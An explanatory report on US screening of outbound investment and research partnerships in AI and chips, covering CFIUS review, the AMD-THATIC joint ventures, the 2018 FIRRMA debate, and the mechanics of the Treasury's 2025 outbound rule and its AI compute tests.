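# Screening outbound investment and research partnerships in AI

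## What governments control when AI money and knowledge go abroad

Outbound investment screening is government control over the investments that a country's people and companies make abroad. Governments ban certain deals, require investors to report them, or review them one at a time. Outbound screening is newer than inbound screening, in which a government examines foreign purchases of companies at home. In the United States, an interagency body called the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does the inbound screening. When the US outbound programme began in January 2025, it covered AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Universities face related checks on their foreign research partners, usually called research security. Investment and research checks belong together because anyone who wants foreign AI knowledge can get it from an investor, a business partner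 or a co-author, and closing one route leaves the others open.

### Five channels

The simplest channel is a share purchase. Suppose a venture fund in California buys a tenth of a young AI company in Shanghai. The company gets cash and usually other help. Investors in young companies advise the founders, introduce customers and later investors, and help with hiring. A well-known shareholder also makes the next round of funding easier to raise. US regulators call this help the intangible benefits of an investment, and it need not include technical knowledge. Someone who buys a few shares of a listed company brings hardly any of these benefits, so the US rules exempt most such purchases.

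In a joint venture, two companies set up and own a third. The foreign partner often contributes technology and experienced managers as well as money, while the local partner brings staff, premises and customers. The venture cannot work unless know-how crosses the border, and the engineers who learned on the job remain in the local country if the partners later fall out. Foreign firms in China have not always entered these arrangements freely. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) describes Chinese policies that require foreign firms to localize production and transfer technology to Chinese firms as a condition of operating in the market.

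A company can also open its own laboratory abroad, a form of greenfield investment (starting a new operation rather than buying a stake in an existing one). The money and, formally, the knowledge stay inside the company, but employees can leave. Local researchers who spend a few years there learn how the company trains and tests its models, and they can take that experience to a rival or to a firm of their own.

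Under a technology licence, a foreign company pays the owner of a patent, a piece of software or a trained model to use it, so money flows in the opposite direction from an outbound investment. The licence sometimes includes documentation and training for the foreign company's engineers. Neither side needs to own any part of the other.

A joint research project may involve very little money. The partners share methods, data, code and students, and they often publish the results openly. Each partner also gains experience from doing the work that it couldn't get from the published paper, and this experience matters more in some fields than in others. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found European-Chinese AI projects on target tracking, cybersecurity and biometric recognition, some with Chinese partners it considers risky.

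Knowledge also comes back through these channels. MERICS describes the exchange with China as increasingly two-way, now that China is a leading producer of AI research, and says Europe has an interest in cooperating where China is ahead. In *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that American firms in China earn revenue, learn about technologies and trends there, and keep customers on American-built systems. It argues that if Washington forced them out, Chinese firms would gain the scale that American firms lost. So a control on any of the five channels gives up some benefits even when it works as intended, though these arguments do not settle how large those benefits are.

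### The worry behind the US programme

The US programme began when President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023. In the order, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023), he found that "countries of concern" have long-term strategies to advance technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities, and that they remove the barriers between civilian business and the defence industry. Progress in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology would help them build more sophisticated weapons and break cryptographic codes. Certain American investments risk making this threat worse by speeding that progress, because American money often brings greater standing, managerial help, access to talent and markets, and easier access to further finance.

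On this reasoning Biden declared a national emergency, which let him regulate private transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He wrote the order in general terms, but its annex lists only China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

The argument for these controls rests at least as much on the help investors provide as on their money. In *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the rule that carries out the order, the U.S. Treasury Department stated that US investments "are often more valuable than their capital alone". It added that private firms increasingly develop and finance the technology behind new military systems, and that the risk is greater where a government seeks to compel firms to share what they have with its security services. On this view, even a start-up with no military customers can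 be a concern.

The order contains no estimate of how much difference American investors make. In *A New National Security Instrument* (2023), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Emily Benson and Gregory C. Allen expected the programme to cover few transactions and judged the US impact on Chinese AI development to be minimal. They still supported the programme as a way to reduce exposure to the risk. They also reported a congressional estimate that more than $200 billion of US capital sits in Chinese firms with military ties, but warned that the available data make the figure nearly impossible to confirm. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Luong (2024) shared the concern about capital and intangible benefits reaching Chinese military AI. She advised scoping the programme carefully and working with allies to track venture capital and private equity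 going into Chinese AI companies. The case for the order thus rested mainly on how US investment could help Chinese military AI, with little measurement of whether it did, and the reporting duty was partly meant to collect the missing data.

### Four instruments

Outbound rules joined a set of older controls. Different events trigger each of them, and different people make the decision.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides |
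|---|---|---|
| Inbound screening | A foreign investor buys into a domestic company | A government body, deal by deal (CFIUS in the United States) |
| Outbound investment rules | A country's own investor does a listed kind of deal with certain foreign companies | In the United States, the investor applies the rule and the Treasury enforces it |
| Export controls | Listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad, or the knowledge goes to a foreign national at home (a "deemed export") | A licensing agency, on application |
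| Research security | A researcher, project or institution has a foreign tie that could lead to misuse | Funders and universities, often under government rules |

Washington thought its existing rules missed deals like the Californian fund's. When the fund buys shares in Shanghai, no American company changes hands, so CFIUS has nothing to review. If the fund sends only money and advice, with no listed technology, it needs no export licence either. Benson and Allen called this a conspicuous gap in US authority.

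The Treasury also argued that export controls already denied China many of the technologies in question, and that American investment could weaken those controls by helping Chinese firms learn to make the technologies at home. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (2023), quotes that explanation and describes the order as part of a larger system that includes inbound review, export restrictions and efforts against economic espionage.

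The instruments cover the five channels unevenly. A joint venture in China can fall under the outbound rules as an investment and under export controls for the technology that goes into it. The Congressional Research Service lists the transactions covered by the outbound programme as share purchases, some loans, greenfield investments, joint ventures and certain stakes in foreign funds. A licence on its own is not on that list, so it is restricted mainly by export controls, and only if the technology is listed. Joint research meant for publication is largely exempt from US export controls as fundamental research, which often leaves research security as the only check.

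Using an investment rule to stop the flow of advice and contacts is also odd. One commenter told the U.S. Treasury Department that its draft rule really sought to regulate access to expertise and professional networks. The commenter argued that this would restrict the sharing of information, which the emergency-powers law does not allow. The Treasury replied that the rule regulates transactions, not the export of information. That may well be good law, but it means that an American who coaches a Chinese AI company without taking a stake in it or entering any other covered deal falls outside the outbound rule, even if an investor would have offered the same coaching.

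### Three legal designs

A government can write an outbound control as a ban on a category of deals. Officials define the category in advance, and investors work out for themselves whether a deal falls inside it. Investors don't have to wait for permission, and the state doesn't need a large staff to read applications. But the results depend on how well officials define the category. A definition that is too narrow lets harmful deals go ahead legally, while one that is too broad blocks harmless deals without anyone reviewing their particular facts.

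A duty to notify does not by itself stop an investment. Under the US programme, an investor may complete a notifiable deal and tell the Treasury up to 30 days later. The Treasury wanted these reports to see the volume and nature of such investments and to shape later policy. It has received about 100 of them in roughly 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The Treasury can still enforce the duty. In July 2026 it fined a US-based company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, as ABC News reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

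In case-by-case review, officials examine each deal before deciding whether it may stand. CFIUS works this way for inbound investment. It can clear a deal, or accept it on conditions that reduce the risk, such as limits on what the foreign owner may see. Officials can thus distinguish a harmless deal from a dangerous one in the same industry. But review takes time and staff, requires confidential information from the companies, and has outcomes that are harder to predict.

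The US outbound programme combines a ban with a duty to notify. It is nicknamed "reverse CFIUS", but it does not review transactions case by case. The nickname fits an earlier bill in Congress, H.R. 3136, which proposed a review process broadly similar to that of CFIUS. People also used it for the executive order, although the Treasury had announced from the start that it did not plan such reviews. *The United States Establishes the Foundation for a New Outbound Investment Regime*, by the law firm Dechert, explains that an investor whose deal falls under the ban cannot offer safeguards in exchange for approval, as a foreign buyer can with CFIUS. The closest the programme comes to case-by-case review is an exemption, which the Treasury may grant when it finds a transaction to be in the national interest.

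Investors classify their own deals, so disputes tend to come afterwards. For example, the Treasury struggled to justify its inquiry into an American fund's investment in Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, as Rhodium Group recounts in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already had outbound regimes in 2023, though Benson and Allen noted that these differed from the American one and were little used. China is building up its own outbound restrictions, according to Rhodium Group.

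### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- August 2018: Congress strengthened CFIUS through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. Lawmakers had also considered outbound controls, but they diluted or dropped them, partly under business pressure, and reformed export controls instead.
- May 2023: At their summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7 countries recognized that measures on outbound investment "could be important" alongside export controls and inbound screening.
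- July 25, 2023: The US Senate voted 91 to 6 for a bill that would have required investors to report certain outbound deals without banning any. It did not become law that year.
- August 9, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14105.
- October 28, 2024: The U.S. Treasury Department issued the final rule under the order.
- January 2, 2025: The rule took effect.
- February 2025: President Donald Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that promised faster handling of investment from allies and, as ExecutiveGov (2025) reported, the use of CFIUS to restrict Chinese investment in US technology.
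- December 18, 2025: The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) gave the outbound programme a basis in statute and extended it to more countries. The law firm Orrick, in *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), advised that the existing rule would stay in force until new regulations replaced it.
- October 22, 2026: The Treasury proposed those regulations. They would ban US investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, where the existing rule bans some such deals and only requires notice of others, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).
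- December 7, 2026: Public comments on the proposal are due. The COINS Act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

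## How US reviews of foreign buyers came to touch joint ventures and partnerships

CFIUS dates from a 1975 executive order, so it had almost five decades of practice when the US government began to write outbound rules. The Treasury chairs the committee and also runs the outbound programme. Years before that programme existed, Defense Department officials tried to use a CFIUS review to stop a large outward transfer of chip technology. They failed because a CFIUS review requires a foreign purchase, and the deal did not involve one.

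### A CFIUS review, step by step

A review normally begins when the foreign buyer and the American target file together, usually voluntarily. The law requires a filing for certain investments in US firms that make critical technologies, and for some purchases by investors in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Many companies file when they don't have to because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbour", meaning the government will not reopen it unless the parties misled CFIUS or broke their commitments. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that CFIUS's power to call in an unfiled deal never expires.

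The parties can file a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days, sometimes by asking for a longer form called a notice. A notice opens a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can then investigate for up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances.

During that time, officials from nine departments and White House offices assess the risk to national security, the only ground on which they may object. CFIUS's regulations divide that risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the buyer's intent and ability to do harm, vulnerability is whatever makes the American business open to harm, and consequence is the damage to national security if the buyer exploited that weakness. A buyer with military ties poses little risk if it wants a chain of bakeries, but a serious one if it wants the only domestic supplier of a radar chip.

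If officials think they can contain the risk, they negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement. The measures CFIUS adopted in 2025 included limits on sharing intellectual property, separate computer networks, and government-approved security officers. Agencies check compliance through reports, audits and inspections. CFIUS told Congress that they made 40 site visits in 2025 and were monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of that year.

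If no agreement would resolve the security concerns, the parties usually withdraw their filing and give up the deal. Otherwise CFIUS can refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The President can block a pending purchase or order the buyer to sell a business it already owns. He must announce the decision, but the law keeps what the companies told CFIUS confidential, with few exceptions.

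### AMD's joint ventures with THATIC

In April 2016 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a Californian chip designer then short of cash, announced a joint venture with a Chinese company, Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC). AMD would contribute engineers and its designs for x86 processors, the type found in most personal computers and servers. According to *China Calling* (Smith, 2016), THATIC would contribute the financing and the remaining technical resources, and AMD would earn $293 million in licensing fees.

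The partners set up two linked companies, according to the Wall Street Journal report *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019). AMD controlled the first, which licensed the x86 designs and managed production of the chips. The Chinese side controlled the second, which did further design work and sold the finished products. This arrangement let AMD keep control of the company that handled its intellectual property, while its partners could present the result as a Chinese chip. THATIC's majority owner was Sugon, a supercomputer maker that described serving China's national defence as its basic mission.

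Pentagon officials learned of a presentation in China in which the partners said the deal could make China a leader in processors. They pressed AMD to file with CFIUS. AMD replied that the committee had no jurisdiction, and the Treasury came to agree. AMD had put its designs into a company there that AMD itself controlled, so no foreign person had gained control of an American business.

Export controls did not stop the deal either. AMD had removed the parts of the design that required a licence, such as the encryption technology, which the Chinese side did not need. AMD says the Commerce Department told it before any transfer that the technology was unrestricted. In June 2017 the department told AMD in a letter that it suspected a violation, and AMD replied that it was complying. Defense officials eventually took the rare step of submitting the deal to CFIUS on their own, but the filing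 remained unresolved.

In June 2019, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon, THATIC and both ventures to its Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Nobody may send US-controlled goods or technology to a listed company without a licence, and the bureau would normally refuse one for these companies. The bureau said it listed Sugon because the company had publicly acknowledged military users of its computers, and listed THATIC and the ventures because of Sugon's ownership.

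The listing cut off further American help, but the designs had already been shared, and chips based on them were in production. How much China gained is disputed. A retired general who had worked on the case at the National Security Council called the technology "the keys to the kingdom". AMD told Fortune (2019) that no agency had objected to the ventures and that the technology performed worse than other products on sale. TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) argued that the companies had dressed up imports as a domestic breakthrough. On that view, the deal did little to reduce China's dependence on American chips.

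THATIC, now called Hygon Information Technology, survived the listing. Its revenue rose about 58 percent in the first nine months of 2026 on demand for processors and AI chips (Li, 2026, *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand*). *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) places it among the firms competing to fill the gap that US export controls left in the Chinese market. These sales make it hard to see Hygon as a mere reseller of imported technology, but they don't show how much AMD contributed to its success, because Hygon has had seven years since the listing to do its own engineering.

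In April 2016, AMD also sold 85 percent of its two chip-packaging plants, in China and Malaysia, to affiliates of the Chinese firm Tongfu for about $371 million. A Chinese state chip fund backed the buyers. CFIUS did not review that sale either. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* concludes that export controls govern the movement of items, so they cannot recover technology that a contract has already permanently transferred.

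### The clause Congress dropped in 2018

In November 2017 Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger introduced the bill that became the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). Their draft would have given CFIUS power over deals like AMD's. Mondaq's *Revised CFIUS Bill Receives Unanimous Approval in House and Senate Committees* reproduces the wording, which covered any deal in which an American critical technology company gave a foreign person intellectual property together with "associated support", through a joint venture or otherwise. The draft exempted ordinary customer relationships.

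This clause would have covered deals in which an American company supplied both intellectual property and support, regardless of who owned what. A technology licence would have counted if the company also sent engineers to explain the technology, but a patent licence alone would not. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, the sponsors wanted the government to be able to alter or block such deals when they could release important new technologies that the export control lists did not yet cover.

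General Electric and IBM were among the companies that objected. Businesses feared that CFIUS would interfere in their activities abroad. The clause was broad, and a multinational that builds engines or computers with foreign partners routinely gives them designs and technical help. It would have struggled to tell which of those arrangements needed a filing.

The Senate Banking Committee removed the clause in May 2018. Covington's *CFIUS Developments Senate Banking Committee Releases Draft Managers Amendment to FIRRMA* (2018) describes the committee's substitute, which relied on export licensing instead. The government would identify sensitive new technologies and require a licence, at a minimum, to transfer them to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Companies could still sell or license finished items, with some associated technology, without meeting this requirement.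 BSA (2018), the software industry's trade association, welcomed the switch from CFIUS review to export controls.

Congress enacted this approach in August 2018 as part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), alongside FIRRMA. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Enacts the Export Controls Act of 2018* (2018) notes that officials must consider intelligence about the threat when they review licence applications for these technologies. For joint ventures, the act also lets the Commerce Department ask who holds significant stakes in the foreign partner.

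The dropped clause would have let officials review the deal itself, including who the partner was and what the American engineers would teach. Without it, a licensing officer reviews a joint venture only if it involves a listed technology or a listed recipient. AMD had already shown how a company could remove the listed parts of a design and transfer the rest. ECRA could prevent a repeat only if the Commerce Department added new technologies to its lists before companies shared them. It also did not cover investors' money and advice, which Biden's order addressed five years later.

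### Cases involving AI and its hardware

CFIUS continued to scrutinize inbound investment in semiconductors. Winston & Strawn's *What Dealmakers Need to Know About CFIUS and Semiconductors* (2025) lists seven deals that presidents have blocked, three of them in semiconductors. Obama stopped a Chinese fund from buying Aixtron, a maker of chip production equipment, in 2016. Trump stopped the Chinese-backed Canyon Bridge from buying an American chip company in 2017.

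The first notable AI case involved a minority stake. Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large AI chips, had agreed to sell $335 million of shares to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group that was also its main customer. American officials had worried about G42's earlier ties to Chinese companies. Cerebras and G42 filed with CFIUS, then changed the deal to non-voting shares and argued that the deal no longer needed a review. The case still delayed Cerebras's planned stock market listing. On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment. The committee did not publish its reasons. Microsoft's investment in G42, by contrast, sent American money abroad, so CFIUS had no foreign purchase to review.

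On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems within 120 days. Jupiter, also Californian, makes video walls and related equipment for control rooms, and Suirui had owned it since 2020. The Treasury cited the risk that someone could compromise Jupiter's products in military sites and critical infrastructure. The case has less to do with AI than the other two, but it shows that a buyer without clearance can be ordered to sell a company five years after buying it.

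The HieFo order of January 2, 2026 comes closer to the concerns behind outbound controls. In 2024, HieFo bought the chip business of Emcore, a US supplier to the aerospace and defence industries, for about $3 million. The business makes indium phosphide chips, which are used in the optical links that carry data between computers, including those in AI data centres. HieFo is a Delaware company, but Trump found that a Chinese citizen controlled it and ordered it to sell the business within 180 days. The Treasury cited possible access to Emcore's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and the risk that HieFo would divert the chips away from the United States. Even a small purchase by a US-registered company can therefore end in a forced sale if it could give a foreign owner access to expertise.

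CFIUS does not have to follow its earlier decisions, and it explains few of them, so these cases give companies less guidance than court rulings would.

### A year of filings, and a fast track

Presidential orders are rare. Most cases end in clearance, and CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 109 | 116 | 140 |
| Notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
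| Investigations | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Presidential decisions | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Companies often withdraw a notice only to gain time. They withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, mostly after learning that CFIUS had found a risk and wanted conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because they and CFIUS could not agree on safeguards and three for commercial reasons. CFIUS applied mitigation measures or conditions to 25 notices, about 12 percent.

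Kirkland & Ellis (2026) infer from these figures that the committee is taking a harder line, because the share of notices with mitigation held steady while abandonments on security grounds increased. But the government shut down for about six weeks in late 2025. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the shutdown probably added to the refilings and extensions and reduced the number of inquiries into unfiled deals. The rise in withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that the committee has become tougher, and seven abandoned deals are too few to establish a trend.

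CFIUS also searches for deals that the parties did not file. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings.

The Treasury wants to spend less time on investors it already knows. It announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025, tested it with a group of frequent filers, and asked for public comments in February 2026. Under the plan described in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), an investor would answer a long questionnaire about its owners, staff, holdings and foreign ties before it had a deal to file. CFIUS could then start a review with much of the background work done, though taking part would not guarantee approval.

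The proposed entry tests would require an investor to have brought at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and to expect another within twelve months. The investor could not have its headquarters in an "adversary country" such as China, and the government of such a country could not hold more than 10 percent of it. A single director or senior officer with an adversary country's nationality would disqualify it, as would equipment from companies on certain US lists, including the Entity List. An AI investor from the Gulf with Huawei hardware in its data centres would therefore fail, however little influence China had over its decisions.

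The Treasury reports that CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, about 70 percent of them in the first stage. The programme would therefore save most well-known investors time and paperwork without changing the result.

### Would case-by-case review suit outbound deals better?

The outbound programme kept parts of this system. The Treasury can void a prohibited investment or force the investor to sell, as the Congressional Research Service explains, much as the President can after a CFIUS review. The programme also brought joint ventures back under investment control, seven years after Congress took them out of FIRRMA. But it left out individual review, negotiated safeguards and the safe harbour that came with them.

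Supporters of individual review can point to harmless deals that fall into a restricted category. A fund might want to back a Chinese company whose medical imaging software meets the technical definition of a restricted AI system. A reviewer could look at the company's customers and approve the investment, and could also forbid the fund to take a board seat or offer technical help. A company with clearance would also know that its deal was allowed.

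The Treasury received roughly 100 outbound notifications in 21 months, or about 57 a year, a sixth of CFIUS's caseload in 2025. Case-by-case review would probably bring more, because investors who now avoid prohibited deals would apply for permission, and cautious ones would file harmless deals to get a safe harbour. Delay is a bigger problem for start-ups. CFIUS cases that went to investigation took an average of 83 days in 2025, excluding the shutdown, and a young company raising money may not wait that long for an American investor.

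Safeguards would also be much harder to enforce. When a foreign company buys an American one, US officials can inspect its offices, approve its security officer and fine it, but they can't inspect a laboratory in Shanghai to check what an investor has taught the engineers. They could put conditions on the American investor, but introductions and informal advice leave few records. A Chinese company has little reason to show its records to the US Treasury, so reviewers would often have to rely on what the investor knew.

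CFIUS usually asks what would happen if a particular buyer got a particular business. Outbound controls respond partly to the combined effect on Chinese AI of many investments, each of which may look too small to matter. If officials judged these investments one at a time, they could approve all of them and end up with the result they wanted to avoid. Banning a category of investments avoids this problem.

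These objections are strongest against reviewing venture capital deals, which are numerous, quick and hard to monitor. They are weaker for a large joint venture, which takes months to negotiate anyway and leaves an American partner in control of its own designs and engineers. Officials could tell that partner which designs to keep at home. It would therefore make more sense to add review of such ventures to the outbound rules than to replace the whole programme with review.

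A formal review would have made the agencies decide on AMD's deal before the technology left, but they might still have allowed it. AMD says it briefed the Defense and Commerce departments, among others, from 2015 and met no objections. However, soon after Pentagon officials learned how the partners promoted the deal in China, they were looking for ways to undo it.

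## How the US outbound rule in force since 2025 works

Under the 2025 rule, an investor has to classify its own deal as prohibited, notifiable or neither. AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the regulation's text. The regulation's definitions amount to a checklist covering the investor, the target, the kind of deal, the target's technology and what the investor knew. The investor normally has a duty only if the deal meets the test on every point.

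### The investor

A US person is any American citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. A French citizen who buys into a Chinese AI company while in New York is therefore a US person for that deal.

The foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, but its American parent has duties for the subsidiary's actions. An American is the parent of a foreign entity if they hold more than half of its votes or of the voting power on its board. A foreign fund's general partner and investment adviser also count as its parents, so an American firm can be responsible for the deals of a Cayman Islands fund in which it owns nothing.

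When an American company owns part of a foreign company through another company, the share it counts as holding depends on whether the company in between is its subsidiary. Suppose an American company holds 60 percent of a Dutch company, which holds 55 percent of a Singaporean one. Because the Dutch company is a subsidiary, the American company counts as holding the full 55 percent, which makes it the parent of the Singaporean company too. If it held only 40 percent of the Dutch company, it would count as holding 40 percent of 55 percent, or 22 percent, and would have no duty for the Singaporean company's deals.

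A parent must report its foreign entity's notifiable deals as if they were its own. It must also take "all reasonable steps" to prevent deals that the rule would forbid a US person from making. To judge those steps, the Treasury looks at whether the parent used its shareholder rights, trained staff, and set up and audited internal controls.

In July 2026, Treasury fined Amidi, LLC, the parent of the organization that does business as Plug and Play Tech Center, $200,000 for breaching this reporting duty. It was the programme's first civil penalty, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). A Chinese fund controlled by Amidi had invested in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company, in April 2025, and Amidi had to report the investment even though both the fund and Noematrix were Chinese.

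Individual Americans who work for foreign investors have a narrower duty. An American director of a Hong Kong fund with no American parent may not approve a deal that the rule would prohibit a US person from making. The director can comply by staying out of the decision, the deal documents and the negotiations with the target, and the fund can then go ahead. This duty applies only to prohibited deals, so the director can vote for a notifiable one and nobody has to tell the Treasury.

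### The target

A covered foreign person is usually a "person of a country of concern" that does listed work in AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. For now the only country of concern is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The term "person of a country of concern" covers Chinese citizens and permanent residents, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. It also covers the Chinese government, the bodies it controls, and companies with their headquarters, main place of business or registration in China. A company anywhere counts if such people or entities together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. Any company in which that company holds at least half also counts.

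The rule can even cover investments in American companies. If a Chinese citizen without a green card founds an AI start-up in California and keeps most of the shares, an American investor has to treat it much like a start-up in Beijing. One commenter warned in 2024 that this could cut start-ups in the United States off from American money. The U.S. Treasury Department kept the definition that covers these companies because their owners would still have ties to China.

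The rule covers a Chinese company even if it does only a little listed work. The Treasury argued that an investor's advice and reputation help the whole company, and that nobody could confine those benefits to its harmless divisions. A large Chinese e-commerce group with one small team working on listed AI is therefore a covered foreign person. A company that only sells to an AI developer is not covered, provided it does no listed work itself.

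The definition also extends to companies outside China that depend financially on covered Chinese ones. Without this part, an American could avoid the rule by investing in a foreign holding company. The holding company must have a board seat, shares or votes in the Chinese company, or a contractual power to direct its management. The contractual power is there partly because some Chinese businesses use "variable interest entities", in which a company abroad controls the Chinese business by contract without owning it. The holding company is then itself a covered foreign person if more than 50 percent of any one of four annual figures comes from, or goes through, such Chinese companies:

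- revenue
- net income
- capital expenditure
- operating expenses

The investor adds up the contributions of all the Chinese companies, leaving out any below $50,000. Suppose a Singaporean holding company has revenue of $10 million a year, including $3.5 million from one Chinese AI developer and $2 million from another. Together they account for 55 percent of its revenue, so the holding company is covered. If the second brought in $1 million, the share would fall to 45 percent, and the investor would have to check the other three figures before concluding that the holding company isn't covered.

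One commenter wanted to drop the two spending tests because investors can find revenue and income figures more easily. The Treasury refused, since a young AI company may earn nothing for years. A holding company could spend nearly its whole budget on such a company and still have no Chinese revenue.

Commenters also asked for a published list of covered companies, which would let investors check names automatically, as they do for sanctions. The Treasury answered that such a list would change often and probably leave companies out. Commercial suppliers now sell data that investors can use instead. Kharon, one of these suppliers, also publishes a guide to the rule, *What the Outbound Investment Security Program and COINS Act Mean for Businesses* (2026).

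### The deal, and the exceptions

Buying shares is the simplest covered transaction. Buying a note or option that is convertible into shares also counts, and if the investor acquired it on or after January 2, 2025, converting it later can be a separate covered transaction. An ordinary loan does not count, but one that gives the lender a share of profits or the right to appoint directors does. The rule also covers joint ventures anywhere in the world with a Chinese partner, and certain new operations in China.

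Funds need separate treatment because most of their investors are limited partners, who put in money but do not manage it. An American fund that buys a Chinese company's shares is a US person and has the duty under the rule. When the fund is foreign, the duty can instead fall on an American limited partner if the partner knew the fund would probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology and the fund then makes a covered deal.

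The most important exception covers securities publicly traded on any exchange and in any currency. The rule also exempts shares in mutual funds and index funds registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and derivatives that give no right to the underlying shares. A limited partner is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million to a fund, or if the fund makes a binding promise not to use the partner's money for covered deals.

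None of these exceptions applies if the investor gets more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Those protections include the right to block a sale of the whole company and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution, but not the right to name a director.

The exception for public securities has no dollar limit. An American fund could buy $1 billion of shares in a listed Chinese AI company, if no other sanctions applied, while the rule barred it from investing $100,000 in a private company with the same product. The exception fits the theory that contacts and advice matter more than money. It is harder to defend if Chinese AI companies lack money, because a large and liquid market for its shares helps a listed company raise more.

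In a buyout, an American may acquire the entire Chinese stake in a company, as long as the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. The rule also exempts:

- investments under binding commitments that date from before January 2, 2025
- shares and options that employees receive as pay
- shares that come to a lender in a bank syndicate after a default, if the lender neither runs the syndicate nor can act against the borrower alone
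- some transactions between a US company and its own foreign subsidiary
- certain deals involving countries that the Treasury has designated because they address similar risks themselves

An investor whose deal fits none of the rule's exceptions can ask the Treasury for a national interest exemption. The Treasury then considers the deal's effect on American supply chains, defence production and technological leadership, and it can attach conditions to the exemption.

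### The AI tests

The regulation defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition also includes any software that runs partly on such a system. Because this would cover even a film recommendation service, whether the rule applies to an investment depends on further tests.

| | Prohibited | Notifiable |
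|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The developer designs the system exclusively for such a use, or intends it for one | The developer designs the system for such a use, but the conditions for a ban are not met |
| Cybersecurity applications, digital forensics tools, penetration testing tools, control of robotic systems | No ban on this ground alone | The developer intends the system for any of these uses |
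| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the developer uses primarily biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
| Developer on certain US government lists | Any deal that would otherwise be notifiable | |

The regulation's examples of military uses include target identification, combat simulation, military decision-making, the control of weapons and vehicles, and the design of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For intelligence and mass surveillance, it mentions features such as image recognition, location tracking and the mining of text, audio or video. Commenters worried that any commercial product with image recognition would count as a surveillance system. The Treasury changed the wording to clarify that these features are only examples of what could contribute to an intelligence or mass surveillance use.

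The lists in the last row include the Commerce Department's Entity List and Military End User List, the Treasury's main sanctions list, and the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. The outbound rule applies to a listed company only if the company also does some covered work.

The distinction between designing and intending a system for military use is the hardest part of the rule to apply. A developer that intends its system for the military triggers the ban even if most of its customers are civilians. That leaves the notifiable category with systems designed for military use but not now intended for it, and few companies seem likely to have one. The Treasury admitted that design intent can be difficult to establish, especially at a start-up. It suggested that investors look at who funds the developer, who its customers are, what data it trains on, and what it tests the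 system for.

Commenters asked for exemptions for medical robots, cars and defensive cybersecurity. The Treasury refused to exempt medical or automotive robots because the same control software can serve military machines, and it wanted to know about those investments. Amidi had to report its stake in Noematrix, which makes AI for robots, probably because of the rule's robot-control test. That test has no minimum compute, so the size of Noematrix's models would not have mattered.

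"Developing" a system includes designing or substantially modifying it. A company that puts another firm's model into its own app without substantively changing the model does not develop an AI system under this rule. Fine-tuning another firm's model, meaning training it further on the company's own data, is also exempt if the use is purely internal and non-commercial. This exemption does not cover military, intelligence or surveillance work, or uses that involve forensics, penetration testing or robots.

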